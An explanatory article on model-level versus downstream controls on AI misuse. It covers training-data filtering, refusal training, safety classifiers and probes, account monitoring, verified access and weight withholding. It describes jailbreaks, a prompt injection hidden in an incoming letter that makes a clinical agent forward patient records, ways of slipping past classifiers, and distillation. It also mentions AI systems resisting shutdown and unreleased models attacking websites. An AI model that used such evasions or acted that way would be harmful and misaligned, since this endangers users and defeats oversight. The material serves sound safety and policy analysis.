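# Model-level controls on AI: the case for, the case against, and where they are said to be needed

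## What is being controlled, and who can control it

Model-level controls are limits that the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model places on what the model can do or output, wherever people use it. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to decline certain requests, screen requests with a second automated system, or decide who gets access. Downstream controls are limits applied after the model by the firm that builds a product on it, the defenders of a likely target, or a legislature that outlaws the harmful act. Both aim mostly at misuse, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and sexual images of children. The dispute is over how much to rely on each.

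A model passes through several hands before it affects anybody, and the people at each point can do different things about it.

### One request, from training data to the patient

*Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, a 2026 opinion piece in Fast Company Middle East by an academic who studies AI regulation, gives the example of a company that sells clinics a tool for summarising physicians' notes. After seeing a patient who swallowed a box of painkillers the night before, a physician might dictate her notes, ask the tool for a summary and ask at what dose the drug destroys the liver. That question is ordinary in an emergency department, but a poisoner might ask it in the same words.

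What a model can answer depends first on its training data. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide the making of an AI product into stages, beginning with collecting and cleaning material from across the internet. The developer can filter the material at this stage, but removing every toxicology text would make the model less useful to physicians as well as poisoners. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, concedes in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that removing everything with a possible harmful use would badly damage a model's value in science, medicine and security. It adds that a model may still piece together a dangerous answer from harmless material that the filter let through.

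The developer then trains the model. In pre-training, it runs the data through tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting a vast set of numbers called weights. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. The developer next fine-tunes the model, training it further on chosen examples so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. During these stages the developer has almost sole control. Outsiders have only indirect control, such as a government's power over the supply of chips or data.

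If the developer keeps the weights, the medical software company in effect rents the model. Its tool sends the physician's text to the developer's service and receives text back. The developer can run a safety classifier around the model, which is a smaller automated filter that screens requests or outputs and can block them. It can also pass a blocked request to a less capable model (a fallback), keep records, close accounts, or ask customers to prove who they are. The difference between a model and a system matters here. In an example from Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

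The medical software company has different choices. It can fine-tune the model for clinical language, test the summaries against real cases, require a physician to approve each one and track the errors. It can also tell the model, in standing instructions, that its users are clinicians. The Fast Company Middle East piece points out that neither firm can do the other's job, because the developer cannot foresee every clinical use and the software company cannot easily find weaknesses it inherited with the model.

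The risks are more serious if the company lets its tool act as well as write. An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out tasks, and in a clinic it might order tests or send referral letters. Someone could then hide an instruction in an incoming letter and get the agent to forward patient records. The post *Don't just aim for frontier labs* argues that such hijackings are not properties of the weights because they occur only once an application has real data and permissions, although the model plays a causal part. The software company can narrow those permissions, but the model's developer, several steps away, may not know what they are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) finds that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and that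 none of them can guarantee an agent's safety alone.

Next in the sequence are the clinic, which decides who may log in, and the physician, who decides whether to believe the answer. Only the physician knows for certain why she asked.

The last stage is the effect in the world, which here is that she treats her patient. If a poisoner had received the answer instead, the remaining barriers would all be outside the software: a pharmacist who won't sell large quantities of the drug, hospital staff who recognise the symptoms, and the police. For biological weapons, the equivalent might be a company that checks orders for synthetic DNA before filling them.

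The parties along this path that control more uses of the model know less about each request. A limit that the developer sets applies in every product built on the model, including products the developer has never heard of, but the developer knows very little about any one request. The clinic knows a great deal about its requests but can govern only its own staff. If its tool refuses the poisoner, the poisoner can open another product that runs on the same model. Much of the disagreement over model-level controls is about whether limited knowledge or limited reach is the worse handicap for a given danger.

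### Two senses of "model-level"

The term "model-level" has a narrow meaning and a wide one. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) uses the narrow one, which covers only techniques that change the model's parameters (its weights), such as filtering the training data or training the model to refuse. A classifier that screens requests leaves the weights unchanged, so the taxonomy calls it "system-level". It classifies measures such as supply-chain security as "societal-level".

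The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* groups controls by who is responsible for them rather than by where they operate. The chapter is part of a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the European Union's AI Act, and it applies to providers of the most advanced models. Its list of example safety mitigations includes data filtering, input and output filters, refusal training and restricted access, all of which are the model provider's responsibility.

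Two products from the US developer Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, have identical model-level controls in the strict sense, because they share one set of weights, but very different ones in the broad sense. Anthropic launched both in June 2026, Fable for general use and Mythos for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. With Fable, classifiers watch for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (training a rival model on Fable's outputs), and hand them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With Mythos, Anthropic lifts some of those safeguards. It kept this arrangement in its November release (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

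At launch, Fable 5 passed most requests related to biology and chemistry to the older model. If the clinic's note-taking tool had been built on Fable 5, the physician's question about liver damage might well have gone to the older model too. The software company could not have changed that in its own code.

From here on, "model-level control" has the broad meaning of any limit that the developer applies wherever the model is used, including classifiers around it and rules about access. "In the strict sense" marks arguments that depend on the limit being in the weights. Whether a control is model-level or downstream depends partly on who applies it and where. A classifier that the medical software company runs inside its own product is a downstream control, even if the developer uses identical software for everyone.

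### Words that the argument turns on

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. If the software company had built its tool on Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in the summer of 2026, it could run the model on its own machines, and nobody at Moonshot would see the physician's question or be able to block it. The strict sense of "model-level" matters here because a classifier on the developer's servers can't screen requests to a copy running elsewhere. A downloaded copy does keep its refusal training, but the Frontier Model Forum reports that further training on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo it.

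According to the Fast Company Middle East piece, the US government ordered Anthropic in June to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. A developer that runs its model as a service can withdraw it within hours, but Moonshot could not withdraw Kimi K3 now that people elsewhere have the file.

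A false positive is a harmless request that a control blocks, such as a physician's question misclassified as a poisoner's. A false negative is a harmful request that gets through. For any given classifier, a stricter setting produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. Developers sometimes block requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin. Anthropic acknowledged doing this with Fable 5, whose safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and caught some harmless requests.

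A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The poisoner, for example, might invent a patient, write convincing case notes and put the question at the end. A universal jailbreak gets past the safeguards on a whole class of harmful behaviour, so once somebody shares it, others can use it for many questions.

Dual-use knowledge has both beneficial and harmful applications. Examples include the toxic dose of a painkiller and research on how viruses infect cells, which helps vaccine makers and could also help someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. Dual use makes false positives hard to avoid because the wording of a request may not reveal its purpose.

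Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to carry out a task, compared with working without it. If the poisoner could have found the dose in a library book within ten minutes, the tool gave very little uplift. Researchers measure uplift by giving two groups the same task, one with the model and one without, and they usually let the group without it use the internet. People often confuse uplift with marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and models already allow. A new model might help a novice much more than a search engine would, yet add hardly any marginal risk if an equally capable model is already free to download.

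### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People arguing about model-level controls often confuse whether a control is technically possible, whether a developer should adopt it, and whether the law should require it. The example of the clinic's tool can show how these questions differ.

Whether a developer could answer questions about toxic doses for clinicians and block them for everybody else is a matter of engineering and evidence. The developer would need some way to verify clinicians, and testers could then measure how often the system made mistakes.

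Suppose a control works but turns away one in twenty genuine clinicians. Whether to adopt it then depends on how a company weighs the benefit against that harm, and two careful companies might decide differently. Anthropic made such a judgement with Fable 5 when it accepted overly broad biology safeguards in order to release the model sooner.

A legal requirement raises questions that neither company had to consider, including which firms the rule covers, who checks compliance, and how everyone else reacts. Jon Kleinberg, Hoda Heidari and a co-author who also wrote the Fast Company Middle East piece found in a mathematical model that a weak safety rule aimed only at downstream firms can make the final product less safe than having no rule, because the developer cuts back on safety by more than the downstream firm adds.

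People's answers are more mixed than the slogans suggest. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI safety is not a model property* in AI Snake Oil, are among the best-known sceptics of building safety into models. But they think it is important to train models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, and they want the law to make anyone who hosts a model monitor and report misuse. Someone could just as coherently think that every serious developer should run classifiers but that no law should require it.

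### The main positions

Supporters of model-level controls believe that some dangers, especially weapons that could kill many people, can be reliably stopped only at the model, before it helps the person asking.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, where attackers use its outputs, because a model lacks the context needed to distinguish a harmful request from an innocent one.

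Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some interventions should be applied to the model and others to the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

Critics concerned with civil liberties argue that these controls restrict lawful speech and inquiry, and give a few companies power over what everyone else may ask.

Others argue that controls on closed models are much less useful once the weights of comparable models are public, so effort should go into making society harder to harm.

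In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) discuss only the law and argue that it should mainly target the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, rather than particular models or uses.

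## The kinds of control and how each works

Some controls change the model's weights, while others leave them unchanged. The developer usually applies the first kind before anyone outside the company uses the model.

### Filtering, unlearning and refusal training

Filtering takes place before the model is trained. The developer runs the text it has collected through keyword lists, which catch documents containing particular technical terms, and automated classifiers, which catch documents on a dangerous subject even when the obvious words are missing. It deletes the flagged documents and trains the model on the rest. The Frontier Model Forum gives detailed protocols for engineering pathogens as an example of what to delete. A model that was not trained on such a protocol can't recite it, whatever the prompt.

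Filtering affects only what the model learns in training, though. A user who has a paper that was filtered out can paste it into the conversation and ask for help with it, and anyone who can fine-tune the model can teach it the material later. Mistakes are also slow to fix, because a developer that filtered too little must either repeat the pre-training or patch the finished model.

In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further on examples chosen to overwrite a narrow body of knowledge, such as dangerous virology procedures, while trying to leave general biology intact. Researchers have also tried altering how the model stores and retrieves particular information. The Frontier Model Forum classes unlearning as experimental because the knowledge tends to come back. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can restore it, certain prompts sometimes recover it, and the model may reconstruct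 it from related material it still has.

The Forum lists two more experimental ideas of this kind. A developer could distil a large model into specialised ones, such as one that is good at medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge needed for weapons. But the developer would have to build and maintain a separate model for each use. Or it could train the model on plausible but false instructions for dangerous procedures, so that an attacker who followed them would fail. An honest researcher might rely on the false instructions too.

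Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and changes what the model does when someone asks for it. The developer first writes example conversations, some in which the model declines and some in which it helps, and trains the model to imitate them. People then compare pairs of answers, and further training rewards the model for producing the kind they preferred. Human comparisons are expensive, so developers increasingly have another AI system grade the answers against written principles. Some also add prompts that got past the model's refusals to the training examples. This training works well on plain requests and needs no extra software when the model runs. But a reworded request may still get the knowledge out. Too much refusal training also makes the model decline ordinary medical questions.

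A flat refusal is also a poor response to a question that is usually innocent. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI moved to a method it calls safe completions, which scores the answer rather than the request. Training penalises answers that contain prohibited detail, with larger penalties for more harmful detail, and rewards other answers for being useful. If asked about the painkiller and the liver, a model trained this way might describe the warning signs and how urgently the patient needs treatment, but leave out the exact dose. That would probably be enough for a worried parent but not for the physician, who needs the exact dose.

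### How a safety classifier works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared refusal training with a separate screening system, using a sample of prompts that outside testers had written to extract weapons information from Anthropic's Claude. A version of Claude with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and the refusal-trained version to about 14%. Adding a classifier on the input cut the rate to 2%, and adding another on the output cut it to 0.5%. The comparison probably understates how well refusal training usually works, because the testers had reworded many of the questions to look innocent, but it helps explain why developers have put so much work into classifiers.

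Anthropic's method starts with a document in ordinary English, which the company calls a constitution, that lists the kinds of content to block and to allow. The version for chemical weapons lists acquiring, purifying and scaling up restricted chemicals as content to block, and common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry as content to allow. The list of permitted subjects matters as much as the list of blocked ones, because a classifier that had only seen examples of weapons chemistry might learn to flag all chemistry.

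The next job is to turn a few pages of rules into a large set of labelled examples. Few real conversations about chemical weapons exist to learn from, so Anthropic generates artificial ones:

1. A model without refusal training writes questions that cover every category in the constitution, and then writes answers to them. Each exchange inherits the label of its category, harmful or harmless.
2. Another model removes any exchange in which the first one refused by accident.
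3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. A disguised question keeps its original label, so the classifier learns to see through the disguise.
4. A model invents new attacks, given descriptions of old ones, and these join the set.
5. Anthropic adds a pool of harmless material written by contractors, to hold down false positives.

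Training then turns a general language model into two classifiers. The input classifier takes the user's whole request and estimates the probability that it is harmful. The output classifier has a harder task because users expect to see a reply appear word by word, so the check can't wait until the end. After every token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If a harmful reply in the training set is 300 tokens long, the classifier makes 300 predictions, and training compares each one with the same label, "harmful". During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replaced each token's score with the highest score so far in the reply. This matches how the system works in use, where one high score ends the reply.

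Someone has to decide what probability is too high. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds, one for the input and one for the output, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. Those limits reflect a choice about how much inconvenience to accept. One let refusals rise by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. An earlier prototype, which the team tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service.

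When a classifier's score crosses the threshold, the system can refuse the request, cut the reply off partway, pass the request to a weaker model, or send it to a person for review. Because the rules are separate from the model, the developer can change them without retraining the model. It edits the constitution, generates new examples and trains a new classifier.

A classifier's known limits come from its design. It can only catch content that resembles its training examples, and it has no information about who the user is. If somebody splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, or spreads them over several accounts, each question may pass.

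### What classifiers cost to run

Running extra models on every exchange takes computing power, which was once a serious objection to the approach. The two classifiers that Sharma and colleagues proposed for deployment increased the computing power needed to run Claude by 23.7%.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cut most of that extra compute. It first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the request, since a reply in agreed code words can look innocent by itself. On its own, this change used about 50% more compute than the previous generation.

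The team then put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it. This first classifier screens everything and passes whatever looks suspicious, about a tenth of traffic, to the second. It can flag exchanges readily because a flag leads only to a second check, not a refusal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes similar work on Google's models, traces the approach to a 2001 object-detection system by Viola and Jones, in which a first layer that used little compute threw out the great majority of negatives. This arrangement, along with better engineering generally, cut the compute needed to 28% of the previous generation's.

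Replacing the lightweight classifier with a linear probe saved the most computation. As a model produces each token, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe multiplies these by a set of learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. Because the main model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate model.

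Probes are hard to train because a harmful reply often opens with harmless sentences. Labeling every token of such a reply as harmful contradicts the labels on harmless replies that open the same way, so the probe ends up scoring the shared opening at 50%. To fix this, the team gave the most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, and almost none to the rest. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens at a time so that a single odd word wouldn't cause a reply to be flagged.

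In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange. If its score is high enough, a classifier built from a small Claude model scores the exchange too, and the system combines them:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

During a trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The whole system used 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation and about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips, Anthropic puts the overhead at roughly 1% of the computing used for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

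The system flagged 0.05% of queries in that trial. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which overstates the improvement. In their own results, the previous generation flagged 0.073% of production traffic, and two of their intermediate designs did slightly better than the final one. The final system's main improvement over the previous generation was its lower cost.

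When the probe misses something, the stronger classifier never checks it. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for biology, in which a fast classifier first determines whether an exchange concerns biology. *Exstill* adds that OpenAI's more compute-intensive reasoning-based checker sometimes runs in parallel with the conversation to avoid delays. If that check finishes after the user has read the answer, it can still lead to the account being closed, but it is too late to block the answer.

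### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the clearest case of classifiers determining what a product can do. In April, under a programme called Project Glasswing, the company had given Claude Mythos Preview, its first model of this class, only to a limited group of cyberdefenders and makers of critical software. It judged the model too useful to attackers for general sale. The June release let it sell the next version to everyone while restricting access to the dangerous capabilities.

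Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company sorted cybersecurity requests for Fable into three groups. Clearly harmless requests went through. Clearly dangerous ones included building a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). Ambiguous ones included finding security flaws in a program, which both defenders and attackers need to do. Fable's classifiers blocked the dangerous and ambiguous requests, along with a wide safety margin of requests that were probably harmless. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that shifts the boundary only a little lets through some requests from the margin, which were unlikely to do harm anyway. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch, and kept refusal training and after-the-fact analysis of misuse as further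 layers.

Users saw a notice whenever a blocked request went to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic argued that a reply from its next-best model is much better than a refusal, and that in sessions without a fallback, Fable performed essentially as Mythos would. A fallback relies on the older model being safe for that request. The reasoning is that Opus can't help an attacker with the hardest steps, whatever it answers.

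The Project Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards removed. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists that removed the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cybersecurity ones. One set of weights can therefore support several products, each with its own combination of safeguards.

Two later changes moved the classifiers' boundary without changing the approach. The first narrowed Fable's very broad biology rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that the company rewrote the constitution with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught the dangerous material. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still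 went to a less capable model, by then Opus 5. The physician's question about liver damage is hard to classify under these rules because it involves both clinical medicine, which the update was meant to help with, and toxicology.

The other change concerned policy as much as accuracy. In the next version, described in *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic allows the public model to look for software flaws but not to write exploits for them. The announcement also gives a rough measure of how much the safeguards limit performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, the same model, scored 60.9%. Anthropic attributes Fable's lower scores to its safeguards, which hand some tasks to less capable models.

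Fable 5 also launched with a less visible control. Willison (2026), in *10th June 2026*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that if customers used Fable to develop competing AI models, the system would quietly make the model less effective instead of refusing or falling back. It would do this in about 0.03% of traffic, for example by rewriting the prompt or adjusting the model's activations. The Frontier Model Forum had listed the general idea the year before as an experimental measure against people seeking bioweapons, and warned that degraded answers could badly mislead a legitimate user flagged by mistake. The blogger drkpxl writes in *Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic soon replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback after researchers objected.

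### Monitoring accounts over time

Monitoring is meant to catch misuse spread across many prompts, such as forty questions that may each pass a classifier but together amount to a weapons project. The developer stores prompts and replies by account, and software searches the records for patterns such as repeated probing of one forbidden subject or log-ins from unexpected places. Staff review what the software finds and, depending on how bad it is, may end a session, close the account or call the police. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said the company removes users who consistently try to jailbreak its models.

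All this requires keeping records, and business customers often pay for a promise that none will be kept. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began requiring that all traffic be retained for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. It then devised an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which the records stay in the customer's own cloud storage and automated monitoring runs there. By default, the customer's staff, not Anthropic's, carry out any human review. That arrangement may suit a bank worried about a rogue employee, but it would be less useful if the customer's own leaders were misusing the model.

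Monitoring mostly works after the event. It can stop further questions and give the developer examples for training better classifiers, but someone who needed only one answer already has it. An attacker who opens a new account for every few questions leaves a much fainter pattern. The more closely a developer looks for patterns, the more it learns about customers who have done nothing wrong. Monitoring software may also flag legitimate work, such as a virologist's routine questions.

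### Trusted access

A developer can ask users to prove who they are and relax the safeguards for those who pass, instead of guessing their purpose from the wording of a request. Anthropic's scheme for cybersecurity, the *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), is the most fully documented. As of October, applicants could seek one of three levels of access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

The lowest tier, Defense Access, is open to individuals and organisations. An individual shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes their security work. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and attests that its accounts have certain protections. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Approval allows work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and confirming that a reported flaw is real.

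Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses. It unlocks penetration testing (trying to break in as a real attacker would) and exploit development. A testing firm must provide evidence that an outsider can check, such as an industry accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. An in-house team must document the company's security programme, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and give evidence of its skills, such as professional certificates. Staff need background checks, and access is limited to 75 users.

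Specialized Access covers tests on systems such as power grids, aircraft and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and allows up to 25 users.

At every level of approval, Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and several other things, and it keeps the biology safeguards on. Administrators at larger customers must assign the access to particular teams. A security firm needs separate permission to use the access on clients' behalf, and it can't yet get permission for a product that lets clients prompt the model themselves. The password and device requirements are there to protect verified accounts, which are attractive to thieves.

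A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved by the verification programme in the afternoon. The researcher's work had not changed, but Anthropic now knew more about who was doing it.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which the company developed with the US government, works on the same principle. It gives professionals Mythos with safeguards designed for biological research and development, and leaves the other safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the page for the November version, still lists verification as the way to get access.

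OpenAI has comparable schemes. AppSec Santa reports that in April 2026 the company restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Under OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, selected institutions that already have a service agreement can use a less restricted version of its services. OpenAI first examines their governance, including biosafety and security controls, so it vets the institution more than the individual scientist.

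A company can also share a model's capability without giving customers direct use of the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and return only a finished result, such as a suggested repair for a flaw. Customers can't type in a request for an exploit, so this approach requires much less trust in them, but it helps only with tasks that the product's designer thought of.

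Checking identity addresses the main weakness of classifiers, which is that they process text without identifying the user, but it doesn't reveal intentions. A qualified penetration tester can turn criminal, and a hospital login would show the developer that the person asking about painkillers is a physician, but not why she asked. Verification also favours people with employers, certificates and paperwork over people without them.

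### Staged release and withholding the weights

A developer can also control when people get a model. In a staged release, a small group uses it first under close supervision, then verified customers, then perhaps the public. The developer studies each group's use before admitting the next. The Mythos models followed this pattern, from a few Glasswing partners in April to security products in August and the verification programme in the autumn. Anthropic reasoned that early access would give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers had a model as good. That head start lasts only until another developer releases a comparable model, and supervision gets harder as the number of users grows.

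Everything from classifiers onwards depends on the developer keeping the model's weights private. While the weights stay on machines the developer controls, every request has to pass through its checks, which it can tighten overnight. Customers who want to fine-tune the model must send the developer their data, which it can screen for harmful examples before training. The Frontier Model Forum suggests testing the model before and after fine-tuning to see whether the new training has weakened its refusals.

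Withholding the weights fails if someone steals them. It can also fail more gradually through distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the original's answers, often collected through thousands of fake accounts. The copy may have much of the original's ability and none of its safeguards. Anthropic already used classifiers against distillation, and with Fable 5.1 it also stopped new API customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's reasoning, because people were known to extract the reasoning that way.

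If the developer publishes the weights, whether a control lasts depends on where it is applied. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing models in use and finds that fine-tuning removes the ones inside the model, while those on an outside platform can persist. For example, a cloud company that hosts an altered open model can still screen requests to it. But that is a downstream control, and someone with a private machine can run the model without it.

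| Control | Where it acts | Who can remove it | Does it survive release of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Training data, before the model exists | Anyone who can fine-tune the model; a user can also paste in missing material | Yes, until someone trains the material back in |
| Unlearning | Weights, after the main training | Anyone who can fine-tune the model; sometimes a skilled user, by prompting | Partly; a small dataset may restore the knowledge |
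| Refusal training | Weights, after the main training | Anyone who can fine-tune the model; a jailbreak gets around it for a time | Yes, until someone trains it out |
| Classifiers | Developer's servers, on requests and replies | The developer, for all users or chosen ones | No, though a host can install its own |
| Account monitoring | Stored records of use | The developer | No, though a host can monitor its own customers |
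| Trusted access | Sign-up and account permissions | The developer, sometimes together with a government | No |
| Staged release | Timing of access | The developer | No; publication ends the stages |
| Withholding weights | Developer's storage and security | The developer, by publishing; a thief, by copying | No; release is the end of it |

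## The argument that some controls must be placed on the model

Some people argue that developers should place some controls, though not all, on the model, rather than leave most of them out and rely on everyone downstream to prevent harm. They usually make three claims. The first is that some harms are too large or too permanent to deal with after they happen. The second is that a few developers are easier to hold to a standard than countless applications and users. The third is that some dangers come from the model, whatever anyone builds on it.

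Jérémie Harris, co-founder of the safety company Gladstone AI, made a version of this argument on 5 December 2023 to Canadian legislators studying a bill that included an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 101* (2023) contains his full opening statement.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The law deals with most wrongdoing after the event. A court can jail a fraudster and order repayment, which deters some others. Harris argued that the most advanced AI would soon be too dangerous for this approach. He said safety researchers at the leading companies talked among themselves about near-future systems as weapons of mass destruction. He thought risk on that scale was a real possibility by 2026, when he expected the act to take effect. He therefore wanted the law to require developers to prove, before developing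 any model above a certain level of computing power, that it would lack certain dangerous abilities.

This goes well beyond filters and classifiers, and it fits badly with Harris's own statement to the committee that nobody knows how to predict which abilities will emerge as models grow. If he is right, no developer could supply the proof before training, and the rule would work as a ban.

Harris talked mainly about the scale of the harm, but whether anyone can reverse it also matters. A developer can change a filter that blocks harmless questions by mistake, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology rules, but it can't take back an answer that helped someone release a pathogen. When nobody knows how great a danger is, this difference is a reason to start with strict controls and relax them later.

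The need to prevent harm before it happens doesn't by itself show that the barrier has to be at the model. A company that refuses to synthesise a dangerous stretch of DNA also acts before anybody gets hurt, and so does a bank that fixes its software before thieves find the flaw. Proponents of model-level controls still have to explain why the developer should be involved.

### One developer, countless applications

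Harris argued for some controls on models when he was asked whether the law should regulate models or their uses. In the transcript on openparliament.ca, a site that republishes Canadian parliamentary debates, he says nobody can count the uses of a system like ChatGPT, which might be used in health care one day and space exploration the next. For the most extreme risks, he thought regulating uses one at a time would be a "losing game of whac-a-mole".

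Suppose a thousand products run on the same model, the law requires each to install a biology classifier, and 99% comply. An attacker still has ten unprotected products to choose from and needs only one. If the developer runs the classifier, it covers all thousand products. There are also far fewer developers than products to inspect, because training a leading model takes so many chips.

Controls on the model also spread the developer's mistakes. If its classifier wrongly blocks the physician's question about liver damage, every clinical product built on the model will block it too. The chokepoint also disappears once anyone can download a comparable model. Harris wanted to restrict open release for this reason. He argued that if publishing instructions for a bioweapon is illegal, publishing a model that will produce them for a few hundred dollars should be too.

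Adrian Schauer, the chief executive of the home-care software company AlayaCare, described to the same committee a hypothetical system that helps decide which patients get care. He thought its developer should choose training data carefully and be open about how the system works, but the people using it should be responsible for how they share out the care. He worried that the law would push too much of that responsibility onto the developer.

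Harris would probably have agreed about Schauer's example. He said less extreme risks called for rules on applications, and he considered the two kinds of regulation complementary.

### Dangers that come with the model

Harris also said that some risks come "irreducibly" from the model. This could mean that every product built on the model has a dangerous ability, such as writing malware, unless somebody suppresses it. It could also mean that the model might do something dangerous without being asked. Harris worried about both. He warned that very capable systems might resist being shut off or try to gain control of their surroundings, and that accidents and theft could happen while a model was still in development. He therefore wanted the act to cover research and development as well as products.

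Events in the summer of 2026 strengthened this last point. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes company experiments that led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models were unreleased, so there was no downstream firm to stop them.

These incidents are good evidence that developers must have some duties, but weaker evidence that those duties should include limits on what a model will do for its users. MacCarthy and Beier blame badly designed experiments, and better isolation of the test machines might have prevented the attacks without any change to the models.

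It is harder to attribute the danger of misuse to the model, because malware does no damage without a vulnerable target. In the AI Snake Oil essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to make a model that can't be misused to trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things. O'Keefe replied in May 2024 in *Jural Networks*, his newsletter on AI and law. He thought they had made several important points and some incorrect ones, and he claimed only that intervening directly on the model can sometimes improve safety.

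One good example would establish that some controls must be placed on the model. Suppose two companies offer the same chat product to the same public, but one uses a model trained on detailed protocols for engineering pathogens and the other uses a model whose developer filtered those protocols out of the training data. If the second product leads to less harm on average, the filtering improved safety, even though how much it helped depends on who the users are and what else they can get. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept one such case, refusal training against sexual images of children.

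So the serious disagreement is over how many cases require controls on the model. O'Keefe thinks finding the best point to intervene takes skill and careful thought, and a rough calculation can show what the choice depends on.

### When a block is worth its cost

Take a single request. Let p be the chance that the person means harm, given everything the developer can see. H is the harm they could do with the answer, and k is the share of that harm that a block would really prevent. C is the loss to a harmless user who runs into the block. On average, blocking prevents p × k × H of harm and costs harmless users (1 − p) × C, so it is worthwhile when

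p × k × H > (1 − p) × C

Collecting the terms in p gives the threshold above which the developer should block:

p = C / (C + kH)

An example shows the reasoning behind a safety margin. If C is 1, the unit of loss is one harmless request blocked. For a question that could help someone start an epidemic, H might be 1,000,000 and k might be 0.5. The threshold is then 1 in 500,001, or about 2 in a million. If one asker in 100,000 means harm, the developer should block everybody, including the 99,999 who are innocent, because the block prevents about five times as much harm as it causes.

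If the request is for a persuasive scam email and H is 100, k might be only 0.1, because the scammer could write one without help or use another model. The threshold is then 1 in 11, or about 9%, so the developer should answer unless it has fairly good reason to be suspicious.

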